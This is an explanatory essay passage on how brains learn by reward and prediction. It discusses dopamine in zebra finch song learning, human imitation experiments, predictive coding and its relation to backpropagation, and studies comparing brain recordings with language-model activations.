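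The neurons' firing also seemed to depend on what the bird expected. In ten birds, the computer distorted one syllable about 49% of the time and another about 20%. If a clean syllable scores 1 and a distorted one 0, the average scores are 0.51 and 0.80, so a clean rendition beats the average by 0.49 and 0.20 respectively. Firing after clean renditions rose by 67% and 22%. This pattern is consistent with a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. The falls in firing after distorted renditions don't fit this simple calculation, since they were about the same for both syllables (59% and 63%), but dopamine neurons in animals working for food or juice show a similar asymmetry.

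Gadagkar and colleagues also tested whether the snippet was simply unpleasant to hear. They played recordings of the bird's own song, with and without distortion, while it wasn't singing, and the neurons responded no differently to the two. So the noise was bad only when it resulted from the bird's own singing.

These were artificial errors in birds that had already learned to sing. Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, measured dopamine in Area X while six young males practised, from 61 to 100 days of age. The birds had lived with their parents until about day 47, and finches usually memorise the song by day 35. The team followed 25 syllables across the six birds. They described every attempt at a syllable by 124 acoustic features and measured its distance *d* from the typical version that the same bird sang after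 day 90. They then compared each attempt with the 11 before it:

relative quality = average *d* of the previous 11 attempts − *d* of this attempt

An attempt at distance 8 scores +2 if the attempts before it averaged 10. In the figures as first published, dopamine rose after the best tenth of attempts for 24 of the 25 syllables and fell after the worst tenth for all 25. The researchers also identified, in blocks of 150 attempts, the changes in sound most closely associated with higher dopamine. Over the next few hundred attempts on the same day, the birds' singing shifted in that direction on average.

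Kasdin and colleagues also considered whether dopamine merely followed a direction the song was already taking. They looked at moments when a syllable's development changed course sharply, and found that dopamine was correlated with the new direction and not with the old one. A later *Author Correction* reports that a file-conversion error had clipped 15.9% of the audio data, and that the conclusions held when the team repeated the analyses on the original recordings.

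The researchers measured each attempt's distance from the song the young bird eventually sang as an adult, rather than from his father's song, which is usually similar but not identical. They also found higher dopamine when an attempt contained an element of the father's syllable that the young bird was adopting. Qi, Schreiner and colleagues (2025), in *Dual neuromodulatory dynamics underlie birdsong learning*, independently studied young males practising alone in soundproof rooms. They too found that dopamine in the basal ganglia, the part of the brain that includes Area X, reflects the quality of performance.

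Most of this evidence is correlational, but some experiments have changed song by manipulating dopamine. Kasdin and colleagues cite work in which stimulating dopamine fibres in Area X after high-pitched versions of a syllable led adult birds to sing it higher. Xiao and Roberts (2026), in *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, inhibited dopamine signalling just as adults began to sing, and the birds' songs gradually and severely deteriorated. This is good evidence that adults need dopamine to maintain their songs. However, the blocked signal comes at the start of a song, so the result doesn't directly test the dopamine feedback that young birds seem to get for each syllable.

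### Whether the finch wants to sing like his father

An essay in the magazine Asterisk applies Byrnes's wider theory of the brain to the finches. In this theory, mostly hardwired regions supply the reward signals, and the rest of the brain learns from them. On this account, the finch instinctively wants to copy older birds. His brain learns to judge how well his song matches his tutor's, and uses that judgement as a reward.

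If this is right, a finch learns from his father very differently from how an LLM learns from a document. Hearing a syllable gives him a standard for judging his own attempts weeks later, but doesn't immediately make him better at singing it. The finch evidence therefore supports Byrnes on both the need for a translation and the role of reward, at least for song.

It is less clear that the finch wants anything in the ordinary sense. *Place preference and vocal learning rely on distinct reinforcers in songbirds*, a study from the laboratory that ran the distortion experiments, compared noise bursts with flashes of light. Birds changed their singing to avoid the noise, but were drawn to places where they heard it. Flashes had roughly the opposite effect: birds avoided places where they saw them, but didn't change their syllables. Fewer than 15% of the dopamine neurons in the relevant midbrain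 area project to the vocal motor system, and those were the ones that carried the song errors. The finch seems to have one score that trains its voice and another that guides where it goes. On most accounts of desire, an animal that goes to a place to hear a noise doesn't want to avoid it, even if it changes its song in a way that does.

Under Timothy Schroeder's theory of desire, which ties desire to reward-based learning, the song system might still count as wanting a good match. That is much harder to claim under the more common theory, in which desiring something means being disposed to do whatever you believe will bring it about. Byrnes mostly needs the weaker claim that reward signals train the behaviour, which the experiments support.

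Some dopamine signals seem to teach movements without carrying any information about value, as the research covered in Technology Networks' *Why Do We Keep Doing Things That Don't Feel Rewarding* suggests, so the presence of dopamine isn't proof of reward. A bird that compares his song with a remembered one might also learn more than how well the two match. If he hears that he sang too low, he knows to sing higher. *Dopamine Depletion Affects Vocal Acoustics and Disrupts Sensorimotor Adaptation in Songbirds* distinguishes reinforcement learning from this error-based learning and reports that dopamine matters for the latter too, possibly by affecting effort and the choice of correction.

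A simple version of the reinforcement account also fails to explain how a finch learns a whole song. Such models usually have an actor, which chooses what to sing, and a critic, which predicts how well it will go. In *Learning the sound inventory of a complex vocal skill*, Toutounji, Zai and colleagues (2024) found that the standard model couldn't account for how efficiently juveniles learn several syllables at once. A model with several independent actors that all learn to increase one shared internal reward did better, so the revised theory still centres on reward.

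It is uncertain how far any of this applies to people. *Neural mechanism of dopamine modulating singing related behavior in songbirds* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the bird's song network as structurally similar to the regions that control the human voice. *Motor constellation theory*, a model of how infants learn speech sounds, relies on the same continuity between birds and mammals. But zebra finches have a specialised system for learning one song, while children copy words, games, table manners and ways of holding a pencil.

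### Imitating when there is nothing to gain

In a common laboratory task, people imitate slightly even when it gets in the way of what they are trying to do, which suggests that they don't imitate only because they want to. In *Compatibility between observed and executed finger movements*, Brass, Bekkering and colleagues (2000) had people lift one of two fingers in response to a symbol, while a hand on the screen also moved a finger. The movement on the screen was irrelevant to the task, but people were faster when it matched the one they had to make and slower when it didn't. Psychologists call this automatic imitation.

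The effect normally shows up as a delay, so people mostly overcome the tendency to imitate. Byrnes could also say that copying has been useful so often in the past that it has become a habit. But the effect does rule out the idea that people imitate only when copying serves their present purpose.

A second experiment gives better evidence about how the tendency arises. Watching someone move a finger makes the matching muscle in one's own hand slightly more excitable. Researchers can measure this by applying a magnetic pulse to the motor cortex and recording the muscle's twitch. Catmur, Walsh and Heyes (2007), in *Sensorimotor Learning Configures the Human Mirror System*, first confirmed the effect for the index and little fingers. They then trained people to move the index finger whenever they saw a little finger move, and the little finger whenever they saw an index finger move. A comparison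 group practised the matching movements instead. After the mismatched training the effect reversed, and the index-finger muscle responded more to the sight of a moving little finger than to that of a moving index finger.

Both groups saw finger movements and made finger movements under instruction, but they differed in which sight went with which action. If rewards for copying had created the original link, it isn't obvious why a period of mismatched practice should reverse it. The result fits more naturally with the idea that the brain links a sight to an action when the two regularly occur together. Reward, perhaps including payment, may have helped get the participants to follow the instructions, but it didn't have to determine which sight their brains connected with which muscle. The main limitation is that a twitch after a magnetic pulse shows readiness to move, and the participants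 weren't imitating anybody when the researchers measured it.

Cecilia Heyes, one of the three authors, had already developed a theory that predicted this sort of result. On her account, people learn to match other people's actions to their own, with no inborn mechanism for doing so. An infant who opens her hand while looking at it links the sight of the movement to the motor command for it. She can't see her own face, but she can form the same kind of link using mirrors or adults who imitate her. When she smiles and her father smiles back, she sees a smile while she is making one. The link depends on how close together the sight and the act occur, and on how reliably one goes with the other. If she smiles on eight of ten occasions when she sees a smile, and on only one of ten when she doesn't, the sight is a good predictor of the act. If she smiled on eight of ten occasions either way, the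 sight would not help predict the act.

This completes the account of babbling, because it shows how someone could learn a translation even for movements she can't see herself make. It also allows for imitation that isn't triggered by any desire, because once the link exists, seeing a smile partly activates the command for smiling.

Some neurological patients seem to have lost the usual restraint on such a tendency. François Lhermitte and two colleagues reported in *Human autonomy and the frontal lobes* (1986) on 75 patients, some of whom imitated the examiner's gestures without being asked to. The behaviour was associated with damage to the frontal lobes, which Lhermitte thought normally hold back responses that other parts of the brain would otherwise make to what a person sees. That would explain the skateboarder too. A healthy person could have some tendency to copy everyone she sees,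 while her likes and dislikes determine which of those tendencies she acts on.

Still, the patients are weaker evidence against wanting than they first appear, because some said they had thought they were supposed to copy the examiner. They may have made up this reason afterward, as people do, but they may also have imitated out of a wish to comply rather than by reflex.

### Puzzle boxes and newborns

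Children also copy actions that don't achieve anything. Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching*, showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a puzzle box with a stick. The demonstration included pointless steps, such as poking the stick into a hole in the top of the box, where it only hit a barrier. Both the chimpanzees and the children tended to copy everything when the box was opaque. When a transparent box showed that the poking did nothing, the chimpanzees mostly left it out, but the children kept copying it.

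Psychologists call this overimitation. It shows that the children weren't copying only the parts that led to the prize, but not necessarily that they copied blindly, as some people argue. A child may poke the stick into the hole because she assumes an adult wouldn't bother with a useless step, or because she wants to do things properly or please the adult. Byrnes's theory specifically includes social wants of that kind, so the experiment is evidence against a narrow theory of reward, in which only the prize matters, but hardly against his. It is harder for Sutton to explain, since chimpanzees that can't see how a box works will use another individual's actions as a guide.

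Imitation by newborns would be a more serious problem for the idea that people must learn to translate what they see into movement. A baby a few days old has never seen its own tongue, so to copy an adult sticking out their tongue, it would need some inborn way to match the sight to the movement. Researchers have reported such imitation since the 1970s, and textbooks long treated it as established.

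Oostenbroek and colleagues (2016) ran a much larger test in *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans*. They showed 106 infants nine social gestures and two movements by objects, at one, three, six and nine weeks of age. They compared how often infants made a gesture after seeing it with how often they made it after seeing something else, and found no difference for any gesture. An infant who sticks out its tongue at an adult's tongue may also do so at an open mouth, presumably because it finds both interesting. When the researchers used only a few of the comparisons, as many earlier studies had, they could reproduce some of the old positive results.

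Andrew Meltzoff, who made the best-known early reports, and his colleagues disputed this in 2018. They criticised the procedure and argued that the data did show imitation of tongue movements. The question isn't fully settled, but the case for a general ability to imitate from birth now looks weak. This supports Heyes, as well as Byrnes and Sutton's view that a translation must be learned.

### Heyes's "cognitive gadgets" and Byrnes's reply

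A commenter on Byrnes's essay asked whether people always imitate because they want to, and brought up *Cognitive Gadgets*, in which Heyes argues that people acquire several distinctively human mental abilities, including imitation, from their culture. The commenter's main example was object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight. The commenter suggested that infants may absorb this from living among adults who take it for granted, rather than choosing to learn it because it will be useful, and that they might absorb kindness the same way.

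Byrnes doubted the example because nobody has raised children in a culture where adults think hidden objects vanish, so it is hard to see what evidence could show that culture causes the belief that they persist. He also pointed to a study in which chicks that had never met another animal behaved as though objects persist. As for kindness, people in every culture know they could be mean or dishonest instead, so treating someone well is a choice that depends on what a person wants.

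He then drew much the same distinction as with the ice-cream queue. People may copy someone to get something they already want, such as an apple, or because they admire that person, in which case a social instinct creates a new desire. The commenter mostly conceded the point but still wondered whether early imitation might shape a person's social drives.

Byrnes made the stronger case in that exchange, but mainly because object permanence was a poor example. It is an expectation about the world, which a brain can learn by prediction alone, without converting it into an action. An experiment on finger movements that Heyes helped run, which didn't come up in the exchange, is harder for Byrnes to explain. In that experiment, pairing a sight with a particular action taught the brain to get ready for that action in response to the sight.

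None of this contradicts his claim that a translation is necessary. Newborns don't seem to have one for gestures, finches take weeks of practice to match a sound they already know, and the finger experiment shows that people can relearn one they already have.

The claim that reward always drives imitation is not well supported. Reward signals probably train finches to sing, and people's likes and dislikes clearly affect whom they copy. But associations between seeing and doing can produce at least a tendency to imitate, and no experiment discussed here shows that this tendency comes from reward. Reward could still be involved indirectly, since an infant may first move her hand because moving is rewarding. But reward would then lie behind nearly everything people learn by moving, so it would not explain what is special about imitation.

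On this evidence, the Minecraft model is the closest machine counterpart to human imitation. It too needed examples that linked actions to their visible results before it could learn from watching other players. But people produce those examples themselves, and they have likes and dislikes that affect which observed actions they go on to perform.

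## How a brain could learn by predicting its senses

The woman on the bench learned what happens in the ice-cream queue just by watching it. Predictive coding is a detailed proposal for how a brain could do this. In this scheme, higher brain areas send predictions down to lower areas, and the lower areas send back the errors, meaning whatever the predictions missed. The scheme became well known through a 1999 computer model of the visual cortex, the part of the brain's outer layer that deals with sight.

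### Predictions down, errors up

A "lower" area is one closer to the senses. Neurons in V1, the lowest visual area of the cortex, respond to small features such as short edges. Higher areas combine these responses over more of the scene, so their activity can represent a whole object. The review *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* describes two kinds of unit in a predictive coding network. Value nodes hold the network's current guess, and each has an error node that holds the difference between that guess and the prediction from the level above.

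Suppose an ice-cream cone comes into view.

1. The higher area guesses "cone" and sends down a prediction of the edges that the lower area should be detecting.
2. Error neurons in the lower area subtract the prediction from what the area is detecting. Edges that match leave no error, but a chocolate flake sticking out of the top does.
3. The errors travel up and change the higher area's activity, perhaps to "cone with a flake". This produces a new prediction, and the cycle repeats until the activity settles.
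4. Any errors that remain slightly change the synapses, the connections between neurons, so that the same guess will give a better prediction next time.

The first three steps are perception and happen quickly. The last step is learning, and it takes many examples.

The scheme can explain why some neurons in V1 fire strongly at a short bar but much less when the bar extends beyond the small region they respond to, which is puzzling if they simply detect bars. Edges in natural scenes usually continue, so a brain used to such scenes should expect a bar to be part of a longer one. If these neurons signal prediction errors, they should fire more when the bar is unexpectedly short. The 1999 model, trained only on photographs of natural scenes, reproduced this behaviour. Most of its error neurons stopped showing it when the modellers removed the feedback from the level above.

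In the basic scheme, a higher brain area predicts the current activity of the area below it, whereas an LLM predicts a token it hasn't yet received. *Predictive coding networks for temporal prediction* extends the scheme by adding neurons that store the network's previous guess, which it uses to predict the current one. This is closer to what an LLM does, and to what the woman needs in order to expect an ice cream a few minutes after somebody joins the queue.

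### How precision makes a prediction stubborn

Errors shouldn't all count equally, because an odd shape seen in fog is poor evidence of anything. Predictive coding therefore multiplies each error by its precision, the inverse of its variance. Gabhart, Xiong and Bastos (2025), in *Predictive coding*, give the equation as

ξ = Π(μ − f)

where μ is the activity in the lower area, f is the prediction from above, Π is the precision and ξ is the weighted error.

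Suppose the woman remembers the kiosk as 10 metres away, but her eyes now suggest 14. If her memory has a precision of 1 and her eyesight a precision of 3, the best estimate is the average of the two, weighted by precision:

(1 × 10 + 3 × 14) / (1 + 3) = 13

A network can reach this answer without calculating the average. It starts with a guess of 10 and repeatedly moves the guess in the direction of the larger weighted error, each time by 0.1 times the difference between the two weighted errors. The guess goes to 11.2, then 11.9, then 12.4, and approaches 13. At 13 the weighted errors are equal, because the guess is 3 metres from her memory, which has a weight of 1, and 1 metre from the signal, which has a weight of 3.

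If we swap the precisions, the same memory and the same signal give an estimate of 11, because the evidence now changes the prediction only a little. If the prediction had a precision of 99 and the signal a precision of 1, the estimate would be 10.04, and the woman would hardly notice that the kiosk was further away than she thought.

Yon and colleagues point out that sticking stubbornly to a prediction helps when the evidence is noisy or the world is stable, and that evidence should count for more in a new place or when things may change quickly. They also describe precision as zero-sum, because giving more weight to a prediction means giving less to the evidence against it. Only the ratio of the two precisions matters, so in the kiosk example, precisions of 3 and 9 give the same estimate as 1 and 3.

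*Predictive coding and neurocomputational psychiatry* distinguishes precision from confidence, although in ordinary speech a precise prediction might mean a confident one. Precision is the estimated reliability of an error signal within the brain's model, whereas confidence is a person's judgement about her own decision. She may have no idea how much weight her visual system is giving to her memory of the kiosk.

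### Variational free energy in the simplest case

The loss that trains an LLM is −ln *p*, and its counterpart for a sensory signal *s* is −ln *p*(*s*), the signal's surprise. An LLM can calculate its loss directly because it gives a probability to every token. Surprise is harder to calculate for a brain that explains its sensations by hidden causes, because the brain would have to add up the probability of the signal under every possible cause.

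Variational free energy is a substitute that is easier to calculate and never smaller than the surprise:

*F* = −ln *p*(*s*) + KL[*q*(*x*) ‖ *p*(*x* | *s*)]

Here *x* is the hidden cause, such as the true distance to the kiosk. *q*(*x*) is the brain's current belief about *x*, and *p*(*x* | *s*) is the belief it should have given the signal *s*, according to probability theory. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero only when they match. The brain can calculate the sum of the two terms, even though it couldn't calculate them separately.

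If every distribution is Gaussian (bell-shaped) and its precision stays fixed, free energy is just half the sum of the squared errors, each weighted by its precision, plus a constant. For the kiosk, with a precision of 1 for memory and 3 for eyesight, that is

*F* = ½[1 × (*x* − 10)² + 3 × (14 − *x*)²] + constant

Without the constant, the free energy *F* is 24 if the woman sticks to her memory, 8 if she believes her eyes, and 6 at the best estimate of 13. No guess can bring it lower, because 6 is the surprise, also without the constant, and her guess doesn't affect how surprising the signal is. To make the signal less surprising, she would have to learn to expect a greater distance or, as theories that treat action as a kind of prediction would suggest, walk four metres towards the kiosk.

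### The learning rule and backpropagation

Learning uses the errors left after the activity settles. Suppose the expectation of 10 came from a higher neuron with an activity of 2, through a synapse with a strength of 5. Once the estimate has settled at 13, the weighted error is 3. The synapse's strength changes by the error times the activity times a learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.01, the strength rises by 0.06 to 5.06, and the same activity in the higher neuron would now predict 10.12.

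This rule is local, because the change depends only on the two neurons that the synapse joins. In backpropagation, the chain-rule calculation that trains LLMs, the change to a weight in one layer depends on activity in all the deeper layers. *On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation* explains that many researchers doubt that brains use backpropagation because real synapses seem to change mostly according to nearby activity.

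Whittington and Bogacz (2017), in *An Approximation of the Error Backpropagation Algorithm in a Predictive Coding Network*, showed that the local rule can do nearly the same job. They fixed the input at one end of a network and the right answer at the other, and let the activity in between settle. With all precisions set to 1, the error at a neuron in a middle layer is then

ε = *f* ′(*x*) × Σ *w* ε(next layer)

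where *f* ′(*x*) is how strongly the neuron's output responds to a small change in its activity *x*, and each *w* is the weight of a connection to the next layer. Backpropagation uses a formula of exactly the same form. But it uses the activities from before the network received the right answer, while predictive coding uses the activities after they have adjusted to it.

The two methods therefore make nearly the same updates when the network's predictions are close to correct, and neither changes anything when the predictions are perfect. Their updates also become similar if the error at the output has a much lower precision than the errors elsewhere, because the right answer then barely changes the activity in the middle layers. This also makes the error signals tiny, so the learning rate has to rise, and Whittington and Bogacz admit that learning from such small signals is less plausible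 in a brain.

A predictive coding network can learn well without closely imitating backpropagation. Whittington and Bogacz trained both kinds of network to recognise handwritten digits, and all of them ended up making no errors on the training images and misreading 1.7% to 1.8% of the images held back for checking. The predictive coding networks had an output variance of either 1 or 100, and only those with the larger value closely imitate backpropagation. Some predictive coding networks can also work in reverse. In a simpler test, they trained a small network on pairs of numbers, and it could then estimate either number from the other. A child who has learned which sound goes with a letter needs a similar ability to think of the letter when she hears the sound.

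### Changing the activity before the synapses

Whittington and Bogacz were interested in how closely predictive coding could match backpropagation. Seven years later, Song, Millidge, Bogacz and colleagues argued in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (2024) that the difference between the two is an advantage. In what they call "prospective configuration", the network first finds a pattern of activity that fits the right answer, then changes its synapses to make that pattern more likely in future. Backpropagation changes the weights first, and the activity changes as a result.

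Song and colleagues give the example of a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. It should stop expecting the sound but keep expecting the smell. They model this with one input neuron for the sight of the river, one neuron in the middle, and one output neuron each for the sound and the smell. Every weight starts at 1, and the learning rate is 0.2.

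If each neuron passes on the sum of its inputs, we can work out the first update by hand. The predicted sound was 1 too high, so backpropagation reduces both weights on the path from the sight to the sound. The first of these weights also contributes to the predicted smell of salmon, so that prediction falls too. In prospective configuration, the middle neuron first settles from 1 to two thirds. The predicted smell is then a third too low, so the network strengthens the connection to the smell and weakens the other two.

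| Expectation on seeing the river | Before | After one backpropagation step | After one step of prospective configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound of water (should be 0) | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Smell of salmon (should be 1) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

Backpropagation takes a bigger step here, but as a side effect it lowers the expected smell by more than half a unit for each unit it lowers the expected sound. Prospective configuration lowers the expected smell by about a sixth of a unit for the same drop in expected sound.

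Song and colleagues then compared the two methods on standard machine-learning problems, using the best learning rate for each. On pictures of clothing, prospective configuration learned faster than backpropagation in a network with 15 layers, and reached a lower error when the networks had to update after every picture. It also forgot less when training alternated between two sets of clothes, and earned more reward in three simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. These conditions are relevant to brains because an animal often has to learn from one event at a time. LLM developers, by contrast, average their updates over large batches of text, and Song and colleagues found that backpropagation depends heavily on this averaging. Their networks were small, and each update needed dozens of rounds of settling, so the results don't show that the method would train a better LLM.

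They also simulated two published experiments on people. In one, people moved a stick towards a target while a force pushed it off course, in one direction when the background was blue and in the other when it was red. Later, a single trial combined the red background with the push that had gone with blue. This changed how people compensated the next time they saw blue, although blue hadn't been on the screen during that trial. A network trained by backpropagation couldn't reproduce this, because the trial didn't change the connections from the neuron that represented blue. In prospective configuration, the familiar push reactivated that neuron while the network was settling, so its connections changed.

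In the other experiment, people chose between two options, one of which was more likely to pay out, and the better option occasionally changed. When a choice failed and the person switched to the other option, a brain signal linked to expected reward rose, as if the failure had made the other option look better. Prospective configuration reproduced this rise, but backpropagation did not.

These fits are encouraging but indirect. Other researchers had already explained both results with more abstract models in which people infer the hidden state of the task. Song and colleagues show how a simple network could make that inference, but in these experiments nobody observed synapses changing after the activity had settled.

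### Three claims about prediction

People who say that the brain "runs on prediction" may be making any of three claims:

- The cortex learns by predicting its input and correcting its errors.
- It does this with the circuit described above, in which dedicated neurons calculate errors and pass them upward.
- Everything the brain does, including wanting and acting, is a way of reducing prediction error.

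Each claim is stronger than the one before it, and evidence for a weaker claim is often presented as evidence for a stronger one.

Even some critics of the free energy principle accept that the cortex learns by prediction. In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, Byrnes (2023) gives the example of expecting a falling ball to bounce. If it doesn't, he will expect the next one not to. He calls this self-supervised learning and says it is uncontroversial in neuroscience. *Ex vivo cortical circuits learn to predict and spontaneously replay temporal patterns* supports the idea, reporting that pieces of cortex kept alive outside the brain can learn to predict patterns in time. This suggests that at least some predictive learning requires neither a whole animal nor a rewarded task.

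According to this claim, brains and LLMs can both learn from a stream of data that contains its own right answers, even if they adjust their connections by different rules.

### Looking for the error neurons

Experiments in mice provide direct evidence for neurons that behave like the error neurons in the theory. Vasilevskaya and Keller (2026), in *A Functional Influence Based Circuit Motif*, put mice on a treadmill inside a virtual tunnel whose walls moved past as they ran. Occasionally the walls stopped for a second while the mouse kept running, so it saw less movement than its running should have produced. Some neurons in the upper layers of V1 responded strongly, which makes them candidates for negative error neurons, which fire when there is less input than predicted. Other neurons responded to striped patterns that appeared without warning, as positive error neurons should, although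 an ordinary visual neuron might do the same. *Differential modulation of positive and negative prediction errors by stimulus variability* cites earlier studies in which responses grew with the size of the mismatch.

Missing sounds are a cleaner test of prediction than unexpected ones, because the response can't be a reaction to the sound itself. *Auditory cortex neurons that encode negative prediction errors respond to omissions* reports that neurons identified as negative error neurons also responded when a sound was missing from a predictable sequence.

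Vasilevskaya and Keller then tested how such neurons are connected. They used light to switch on neurons in layer 5, a deeper layer often assumed to contain the theory's value neurons. In the standard hierarchical version of the theory, value neurons should excite positive error neurons and inhibit negative ones. A rival version, in which areas don't form a strict hierarchy, predicts the opposite. Stimulating one class of layer 5 neurons had the effects the hierarchical version predicts, but the influence of the error neurons on layer 5 was incompatible with that version. Vasilevskaya and Keller concluded that neither version's circuit is right as it stands. They propose combining predictive processing with a joint embedding predictive architecture, a machine-learning design in which a network predicts a learned summary of its input instead of the input itself.

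Gabhart and colleagues raise a more basic doubt. Much of the older evidence comes from "oddball" experiments, in which a person or animal hears the same tone several times and then a different one, which produces a larger response. But neurons respond less and less to a repeated stimulus through fatigue, or adaptation, so the different tone would produce a larger response even in a brain that predicted nothing.

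A better test repeats the whole sequence AAAB until the listener expects the B, and then plays AAAA. The last A is surprising even though it repeats the sound before it. Brain imaging and other measures of combined activity found responses to such surprises in many areas, including early sensory ones. Recordings of individual neurons, some from Gabhart and colleagues' own laboratory, found them in fewer areas. In monkeys, the surprising A didn't noticeably change the overall firing of a mid-level auditory area. Neurons in two visual areas fired equally to expected and unexpected images once the researchers had allowed for adaptation. Clear responses to this kind of surprise appeared in the prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain, but in only about 2% of neurons there in one study and 9% in another.

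Westerberg, Xiong and colleagues found much the same in mice and monkeys in *Stimulus history not expectation drives sensory prediction errors in mammalian cortex*. They recorded from the whole visual hierarchy. Responses to the surprising repetition were weak, and they were absent from most visual areas and stronger in the prefrontal cortex.

Gabhart and colleagues prefer a theory they call predictive routing. In this theory, slow rhythms from higher brain areas damp the neurons that would respond to an expected stimulus before it arrives. An unexpected stimulus activates neurons that haven't been damped, so they respond strongly. The brain still predicts, but it doesn't need specialized neurons to subtract the prediction from the input.

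These results concern different kinds of prediction, so they don't simply cancel out. A running mouse expects the walls to move because its movement and what it sees have gone together throughout its experience of the tunnel, and usually outside it too. A monkey that expects the fourth tone to differ has learned an arbitrary rule about a sequence. Early sensory areas might calculate errors for the first kind of prediction, and the prefrontal cortex for the second. The results with omitted sounds don't fit this division neatly, because the auditory cortex responded when a sequence was broken. Either way, the standard circuit is not established. There is good evidence that some neurons signal mismatches, but not that early sensory areas routinely send errors upward about everything unexpected.

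### Whether everything is error reduction

Researchers who found the right circuit in V1 would still learn little about the rest of the brain. Byrnes objects to a single theory that covers both the cortex and, for example, the brainstem circuit that regulates heart rate. A weather computer makes a prediction because it produces a signal now that should match a different signal later. A thermostat has no forecast of the temperature, although one can describe it as "predicting" that a room will stay at 20 degrees and turning on the heater to make the prediction come true. Byrnes thinks the cortex predicts in the same sense as the weather computer, and that using the word for a thermostat too hides what is special about real predictions.

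Byrnes also argues that learning to predict and learning to act need at least partly different methods, because the woman can see what she should have expected but not which queue she should have joined. He accepts that one equation can describe both changing a prediction to fit the world and changing the world to fit a prediction. But the errors in predictive coding correct her expectations, and she still needs a way to find out which action would get her an ice cream.

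## What recordings and learning data show about human and machine prediction

People who call an LLM "just a next-token predictor" usually mean that a person is something more. In February 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander disputed this in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He argues that on the level where an AI is a next-token predictor, a person is a "next-sense-datum" predictor, and that on the levels where a person is something else, so is the AI. His levels are roughly these:

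| Level | In a person | In an LLM |
|---|---|---|
| What designed the learner | Evolution, which favoured survival and reproduction | AI companies, which want profit |
| How it learns | Predicting the next sense datum | Predicting the next token |
| What it has learned | A model of the world and ways of thinking, such as carrying the one in a sum | Probably a model of the world and similar ways of thinking |
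| How its parts carry this out | Neurons, some of which track location with doughnut-shaped patterns of activity | Artificial neurons, some of which track the length of a line with helical patterns |

The process that shapes a learner need not show up in its thoughts. Evolution shaped the human brain for reproduction, yet a monk can take a vow of celibacy. Likewise, a child doing a sum doesn't feel that she is predicting anything, even if she learned to add partly by predicting what her teacher would say after "three plus three is". (Alexander admits that this example is oversimplified.) He also describes Anthropic's research on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Claude represents quantities such as the number of characters already on the line as positions along a helix in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the helix.

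Alexander's argument is a good reply to anyone who infers from an LLM's training objective that it can't think. But the comparison with people depends on the second row of the table, a factual claim about brains. Alexander calls the brain's method a "very close (not exact) analogue" of next-token prediction, and supports this mainly with Wikipedia's description of predictive coding. He needs only the weaker claim that brains learn by predicting their input, not the specific circuit that theory proposes. Language is an obvious place to test the analogy because a person and an LLM can receive the same words.

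### How to compare a brain with a language model

Most comparisons use an encoding model, which is a statistical model that predicts brain recordings from a description of what the person was reading or hearing. The procedure goes like this:

1. A volunteer reads some passages while a scanner records activity at thousands of points in her brain.
2. An LLM processes the same passages. In each of the network's layers, every token produces a long list of numbers, called activations. GPT2-XL, a 2019 model that many of these studies use, produces 1,600 numbers per token in each layer.
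3. For each point in the brain, a regression finds the weighted sum of these numbers that best matches the recorded activity.
4. The researchers use the same weights to predict the activity for passages that they left out of step 3.

Researchers often call the accuracy on the left-out passages the LLM's "brain score". One way to measure it is

*R*² = 1 − (mean squared error of the encoding model) / (mean squared error of always guessing the average)

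If guessing the average gives an error of 1.00 and the encoding model gives 0.96, *R*² is 0.04. Real scores can be about this low. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) measured 0.032 and 0.037 for GPT2-XL in two experiments with short passages. Brain recordings are noisy, so no model could get close to 1. Many researchers therefore divide the score by an estimate of the highest score the noise would allow.

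Testing the regression on passages left out of its training is essential because the larger of those two experiments had only 384 sentences. With 1,600 numbers per sentence, a regression could match its training data perfectly without learning anything that applied to new sentences.

An encoding model predicts brain recordings in the statistician's sense, so even a perfect brain score wouldn't by itself show that the brain was predicting anything.

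### Studies that linked brains to next-word prediction

The most cited of these studies is *The neural architecture of language* by Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021). They tested 43 models on three sets of recordings. In the first, ten people read short passages in an fMRI scanner, which tracks changes in blood flow. In the second, five people read 52 eight-word sentences while electrodes on their brains recorded electrical activity. In the third, five people listened to eight stories in an fMRI scanner.

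GPT2-XL did best overall and, after allowing for noise, accounted for 100% of the explainable variation in one dataset. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to have higher brain scores. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that prediction fundamentally shapes how people understand language. They also found that networks with random weights, which had not been trained on any text, did surprisingly well, and suggested that the networks' design might itself be brain-like.

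Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, looked for evidence that the brain predicts a word before hearing it. They first had fifty people work through the transcript of a 30-minute podcast and type a guess for each of its 5,113 words. People got 28% right on average, whereas always guessing "the" would have got 6%. Each word's predictability for people correlated at 0.79 with its predictability for GPT-2, and people's most common guess matched GPT-2's for 49.1% of the words.

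These people were told to guess, which listeners normally aren't. So the researchers also played the podcast to nine patients with epilepsy, who had electrodes on their brains and only had to listen. The encoding model represented each word as a GloVe vector, a list of numbers based on which other words it tends to appear with. A word has the same vector in every context.

The encoding model could use a word's vector to predict brain activity from as early as 800 milliseconds before the word began. When GPT-2's top prediction was wrong, activity before the word matched that prediction, and activity after the word began matched what the patient heard. About 400 milliseconds after a word began, activity was higher if GPT-2 had given the word a low probability. GPT-2's activations, which depend on context, fitted the recordings better than GloVe vectors did. Goldstein and colleagues concluded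 that brains and LLMs both continually predict the next word, compare the prediction with the word that arrives, and represent words according to their context. They added that the internal mechanisms are not the same.

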